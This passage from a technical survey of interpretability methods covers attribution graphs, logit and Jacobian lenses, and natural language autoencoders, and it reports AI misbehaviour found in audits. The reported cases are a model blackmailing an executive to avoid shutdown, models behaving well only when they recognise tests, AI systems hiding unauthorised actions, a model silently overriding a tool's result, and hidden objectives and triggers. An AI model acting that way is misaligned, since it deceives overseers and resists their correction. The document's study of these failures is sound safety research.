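where Q and K are the head's weight matrices. Every pair of latents, one at each position, therefore raises or lowers the score by its own amount. Goel and colleagues compared the pairs they cared about with 1,000 random pairs. The strongest interference involved a latent they named "refuse and redirect", which usually responds when the model notices a harmful request and offers something else. Paired with latents for harmful phrases, it lowered the attention score by 3.4 standard deviations relative to the average random pair. Paired with the "correct answer" latents, it had almost no effect.

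The refusal latent turns attention away from text that looks harmful, rather than suppressing right answers as such. After a sentence about doing harm, the right option often looks more harmful than the wrong one. Steering against this one latent brought accuracy back to 93%. Steering only the query inputs of certain middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the latent acts through attention.

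The evidence for the other half of the mechanism is mixed. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, as the explanation predicts, but making the right option look less harmful did not reliably help. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm with several latents across many layers. They also found that part of the interference came from activity the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

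An accuracy of 48.1% on two-option questions is close to chance. We would expect a model that chose wrong answers on purpose to score closer to zero, so the result fits interference between two competing signals better than a deliberate strategy. The base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, answered every question correctly even when the harmful sentence was present. Nobody yet knows whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Similar interactions appeared when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. The researchers ask readers to treat all of these findings as preliminary.

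### Tracing a probe's own direction

Attribution graphs normally end at an output token, but they can end equally well at a probe's score. For a probe with direction θ, the score is θ·x, where x is the residual stream at some layer and token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build such graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* to find which latents make a concept detectable on a given prompt. In their example, a neutral sentence quotes a toxic message in a harassment report. The model might sensibly continue with "removed", and a graph for that word needn't include the computation that identified the message as toxic.

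For each prompt they drew two graphs, one for the probe's score and one for the next token, and then ablated latents according to which graph contained them. In Gemma-2-2B this gave the following results for two of the four probes they studied:

| Latents removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
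| only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, more than half of the score comes from latents that the probe depends on but the model's next token does not. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms encode the concept and produce the output. Part of that separation follows from the method, which selects latents that contribute to one target but not the other. The last row is more informative, because it shows that the truthfulness score depends mainly on latents that also affect the next token. The separation also failed in one case, Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the latents found only in the truthfulness probe's graph did not change the score.

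They then asked whether a graph's shape predicts how well a probe works. A regression on 35 measurements of the graph, such as how strongly influence concentrates in a few nodes, predicted probe accuracy across layers with an R² of 0.84. A baseline that used only the layer did no better than chance. The test was fairly easy, because it held out individual layers but kept neighbouring layers of the same concept in the training data, and neighbouring layers usually have similar probes and graphs.

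The traced directions also differ somewhat from the ones the probes learned, because Palit and colleagues used Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to put them at right angles to each other. They treat the resulting near-perfect right angles as a fact about the model, but the procedure produces right angles whatever directions it starts from.

This kind of graph shows where a probe's direction gets its value, which ablating the direction does not. It could be especially useful for the truth probes in the earlier section. If a graph ran mainly through latents for familiar pairs of names, and not through any that respond to "not", that would be a reason to distrust the probe even before it failed on a negated statement.

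### One picture, two organisations

The circuits so far explain single computations, but a network's overall organisation can also matter. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that better performance implies better internal representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms in different contexts. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it. They compare this to spaghetti code, with slightly different copies of the same routine pasted into many files. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism per concept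 and no interference.

Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one image. The network receives a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron does. Such a complete record is impossible for a language model.

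Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by picking the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the underlying networks and gradually added neurons and connections. The researchers converted this network to ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then trained a second network by gradient descent to produce the same image. The outputs look identical, but the hidden neurons in the evolved network build the picture from sensible regularities such as left–right symmetry, while those in the trained network are disorganized. Changing single weights in the evolved network varied meaningful parts of the skull, such as how far its mouth opened, but in the trained network it mostly distorted the picture.

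For example, one network can draw two matching eyes by computing |x|, the distance from the vertical midline, and using it in a single "eye" routine. Another can use separate routines for the left and right eyes. Both networks draw the same face, and a probe for "this pixel belongs to an eye" could be perfectly accurate on either. But changing the eye routine in the first network alters both eyes, while changing one of the routines in the second alters only one eye.

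The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, however. The evolved network developed through many generations of simpler images, and people chose which ones survived. The trained network was optimised only to match a finished picture, an objective that didn't reward keeping the two eyes linked. The contrast could therefore come from the gradual growth, the human choices or the changing goals as much as from gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the same problem with any method that optimises for one fixed objective, so they don't blame gradient descent itself, and they offer the small networks as an analogy for large models.

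Training on broad data should encourage networks to reuse more of what they learn, and the evidence from such networks is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B seems to do calendar sums with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, which is the opposite of fracture. The small image classifiers that Cammarata retrained had few mixed neurons, which counts against entanglement. But Llama models have partly separate directions for different kinds of truth. The hypothesis may well hold for some concepts and not others. In a fractured network, a circuit found in one context could be one of several copies, so it may not explain how the network behaves in other contexts.

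### More than one circuit for a behaviour

Even within a single context, more than one explanation may fit the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network.

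The toy network has the same ambiguity. One can describe it as counting the ones and subtracting 2 if there are two of them. But u1 - u2 equals 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, and u2 equals 1 only when both are, so the output is also

(a or b) - (a and b).

Both descriptions achieve perfect interchange-intervention accuracy with linear maps, so this problem is milder than the one that arises with unrestricted alignment maps. The choice between them matters little here because each is a rearrangement of the other. It matters more in the max(p, q) network, where reporting only p leads to a wrong prediction about the effect of ablating p. Testing for completeness catches that error, but ablating enough combinations is impractical for most studies.

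Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may be acceptable if each lets researchers predict and control the network and that is all they want, but they will need stricter criteria if they want to learn what the network is really doing.

### What a graph leaves out

Attribution graphs omit the calculation that determines where a model attends, which can be a serious gap. In the harm study, a graph with frozen attention would have shown the letter of the wrong option reaching the output, but not that refusal had shifted attention away from the right one. Goel and colleagues had to analyse the attention scores separately to find this shift.

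The transcoder's errors leave another gap in the explanation. They appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path that starts at an error node has no explanation. Pruning the graph then removes more of the computation. Without error corrections, the full replacement model produces a different token from the original model on half of prompts, so the corrections often affect the output.

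Each graph also describes only one prompt. In the toy network, u2 is inactive on the input (1, 0), so the graph contains only a path from a through u1 to the output. The graph for (0, 1) has the same shape, starting from b. Anyone who traced just these two inputs would conclude that the network adds a and b, because u2 appears only in the graph for (1, 1). Ameisen and colleagues also studied the transcoder's weights independently of any prompt, and used them to explain how the model adds small numbers. These weights were generally harder to interpret than the graphs, because many of them reflect interference between latents that are rarely active together.

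Circuits made of heads have a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from a few templates in which only one name occurs twice. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2024) tried variants in which both names occur twice, so the rule "ignore the repeated name" no longer gives an answer. GPT-2 small still tended to choose the right name, and it used the same heads with some extra connections. The list of components therefore generalized better to new prompts than the algorithm that Wang and colleagues had attributed to them.

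### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that over the preceding year it had moved away from complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team said it was disappointed by the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. Some of the reasons concern methods. Superposition makes features hard to separate, particularly when it extends across layers. Feature dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Another reason is that models now reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, so explaining one token explains little of what they do.

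The team's main example is a case where partial understanding was enough. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a dictionary or circuit. The team recommends trying such simple methods first and holding more ambitious ones to the same practical standard. It does not rule out that full reverse engineering could succeed with more time, but calls it one bet among several.

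Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its long-term goal had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

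Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only their text will miss more, so someone has to inspect the activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and they can't wait for a complete account of how it works.

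Cammarata reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what is feasible, and proposes using AI agents to run large-scale experiments on neurons and circuits. Cammarata disputes the DeepMind team's objection about superposition, at least for neurons. The team's objections about long chains of actions and self-repair would remain even if every neuron had a clear description.

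## Translating activations into words

Several methods turn an activation directly into text, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand which property to look for. The methods that need the least compute produce a ranked list of single words, and the most elaborate train a language model to write a description of the activation.

### The logit lens

A language model scores possible next tokens by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to the stream h at an earlier layer:

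scores = W_U norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. This can work because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream along an output direction usually stays there.

The logit lens gives mostly noise in early layers, because the model may store a concept along one direction and use another to output the word. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the output step scores "cat" by the first and "dog" by the second. If the remaining layers turn (x, y) into (y, x), an activation of (1, 0) leads the model to output "dog", but the logit lens, which skips those layers, gives "cat".

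The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a linear map for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It predicts the answer well but tends to skip the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the lenses on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the intermediate step "Mars" to answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers and meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from a constant it adds regardless of the activation.

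### The Jacobian lens

The same paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. In this case it records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when one slightly changes each coordinate of the stream at an earlier layer. The method goes like this:

1. Run the model on 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
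2. For a layer l and a position t, compute the effect of a small change in the stream there on the final stream at t and at every later position t'.
3. Average these matrices over positions and sequences:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)

4. To read a new activation h from layer l, compute softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)) and list the top words.

In the cat and dog example, J_l swaps the two coordinates, so the lens correctly outputs "dog". The logit lens is the special case where J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged.

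The average includes later positions because a model often looks up facts before it needs them. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan", several words before a question about sport. Nanda notes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests.

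Averaging over many texts helps separate a concept from its use in one sentence. More activity along a "spider" direction might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and of "web" in a question about homes, but raise the score of "spider" across many contexts. Averaging can also hide a variable whose effects in different contexts cancel out. In the toy network from the earlier sections, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when b is 0 and lowers it by 1 when b is 1. The average effect is zero, so a lens built from such averages would miss a, although the network uses it on every input.

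Like a linear probe, the lens scores a word by projecting the activation onto a direction. Let u be the row of W_U for that word. Leaving aside the rescaling, a small change d at layer l alters the word's final score by u·(J_l d) on average, which equals v·d, where

v = (the transpose of J_l) u.

So v is the direction in which a small push of a given size raises the word's average score the most, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also explains. A probe gets its direction from labelled examples and can pick up anything that correlates with the labels. The lens needs no labels and provides a vector for every token, defined by its average effect on the output. This average effect doesn't show that the model uses the vector on a particular prompt.

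Researchers can also use lens vectors to describe directions found by other methods. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) approximates a direction as a sum of a few lens vectors, and separately ranks every token by its lens vector's dot product with the direction. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends the logit lens to sparse autoencoder latents. It covers both the inputs that activate a latent and the outputs the latent promotes, including the latent's effects through later layers.

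### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside the activation. For two words with lens vectors v_1 and v_2, they found the combination c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 closest to the activation, then swapped the two amounts:

h' = h + (c_2 - c_1)(v_1 - v_2)

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers' readout, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", while leaving everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the answer that fit the new word the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

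Swapping "spider" and "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping "8" and "6" directly. If the "spider" vector simply contained a little of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in Nanda's replication with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

Another experiment started from directions found without the lens. To get a direction for each unspoken word, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the word and subtracted the average for all the words. They then split each direction into a sum of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens vectors typically explained 10–15% of the direction's variance.

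| What they swapped, on 90 prompts | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The words' lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the direction made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part of the activation held at its original value | 6% |

A small part of the direction therefore produces most of the effect. The last row is harder to interpret, because holding the lens part fixed also keeps the original word in place. In that row, the remainder rarely overrides the lens part, but it might still have an effect by itself.

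Swaps affect some tasks but not others. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 identified its language as French if researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. The readout contained "Spanish" in both cases, so finding a word there doesn't show that the current task depends on it.

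The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 did the line-break task from an earlier section, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used the length in both tasks, but the lens detected it only when the model had to report it.

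### What survives without the lens vectors

In a broader test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vector for any word the intact model was about to output, in order to disrupt its reasoning and not its choice of words. Even when they removed vectors across the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and grammar, and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

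After the ablation, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. On translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, the ablated model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less if the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could then read the intermediate results from its own output. The difference between tasks may also partly arise because writing a sonnet is easier to disrupt than choosing between four given answers.

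At a typical position, about 25 lens vectors were active above chance, and together they never explained more than 10% of the activation's variance. This is another case where a component with little variance has a large effect on behaviour.

The lens's readouts are useful only in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. In later layers, they mostly show the next token. In earlier layers, they are noisy, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack the kind of content found in the middle layers or the lens fails to read it.

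### Refinements and outside tests

Two later versions reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) changes how the gradients are computed and reports clearer early readouts, including concepts the original lens missed. According to the technical notes in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, R-lens treats some factors, such as the normalisation scale, as constants during the backward calculation. The model's activations don't change.

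In *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which includes this change and addresses another problem. The original lens gives positions with very noisy gradients the same weight as all the others. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out words that appear for spurious reasons. In tests, it found the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still a single linear map per layer, so it can't adapt to a particular prompt.

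Nanda reproduced the central findings on Qwen and was convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), which tested a much smaller model, reports that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the author refitted the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences.

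That result is weaker evidence against the lens than it seems, because the lens isn't meant to predict the final answer. In Sonnet 4.5, it was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediate steps. However, the GPT-2 lens was also outperformed on a task where, according to the theory, it should do best. Too little data probably isn't the reason, since Sonnet's lens outperformed the others with as few as 10 sequences. The method may depend on model size, and Anthropic's study did not test models smaller than Haiku 4.5.

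### Training a model to describe activations

Even a perfect list of words leaves a lot out. The lens shows the concept of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that a model reads) as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build them from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the describer, receives an activation h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The second, the rebuilder, receives only the description and outputs an estimate of h. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can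 check whether the activation is recoverable from the description, but can't check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the squared reconstruction error. The rebuilder learns by ordinary gradient descent. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors. The main score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), called R² in earlier sections.

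Without initial training, a copy writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these lists gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

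This objective doesn't reward true descriptions. If the describer wrote "hot" for cold and "cold" for hot, and the rebuilder reversed them, the error would be the same. The sensible starting point and the penalty on straying too far from it make such a hidden code less likely. The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the rebuilder relied little on exact wording. These tests would not detect swapped meanings, because a paraphrase or translation would preserve the swap.

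### Checking the descriptions

Researchers should be able to detect swapped meanings when they already know part of what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tests to check whether a reader of the descriptions could recover facts such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they reveal anything the original text doesn't, because a model that read that text would do well on all five.

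The descriptions also contain inventions. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. When another model checked such claims against the text, it found that:

- general themes were more often right than names, details or quotations
- claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more often true
- deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, on average, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases

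The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can look up. There is no similar way to verify claims about what the model suspects or intends.

Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. In one case, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time. But replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

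The edit had put the word "mouse" into the description, so steering might just have promoted that word. Another test avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 then gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering along the difference made odd answers more common, even though the edit added no numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

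### What the readouts contributed to audits

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages. Investigators therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

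In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, since the path from the precomputed answer was stronger than the path from the tool's result.

The descriptions also appear to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the prompts were and steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. The measured suspicion generally moved in the expected direction. The absolute level of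 suspicion is less informative, because they counted a whole transcript as suspicious if any one of 50 sampled descriptions indicated suspicion.

The Jacobian lens showed similar signs in Sonnet 4.5 during a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output before the model replied. When the vectors for these and related words were removed, the share of replies calling the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda suggests a less interesting explanation for part of this effect. The ablation may stop the model from writing words like "test", which may change what it does next.

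Researchers also tested both methods on a model that another group had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was unrelated, while the logit lens showed neither. AI agents using the autoencoder could identify the hidden objective without seeing the training data, while agents using a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. But agents that could search only the pretraining texts also did well, and giving them the autoencoder's descriptions did not improve their results.

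The describer in that experiment began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study behind the objective. When a description included the study, some of that information may have come from the describer's weights rather than the activation. An auditor can use information from either source, but this possibility weakens the evidence that the activation at that position encoded the study. The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer produced descriptions that included individual biases but not reward models.

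### Content that words may miss

A model may also use information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The line-break experiment showed that the Jacobian lens has a related problem with well-practised behaviour. A description or word list with nothing suspicious in it therefore can't establish that a model has no harmful plan.

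Computing requirements limit how much of a model's work researchers can describe in sentences. Training an autoencoder for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial training on summaries. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the output step, so investigators can run it over a whole transcript and generate descriptions only for the positions that look strange.
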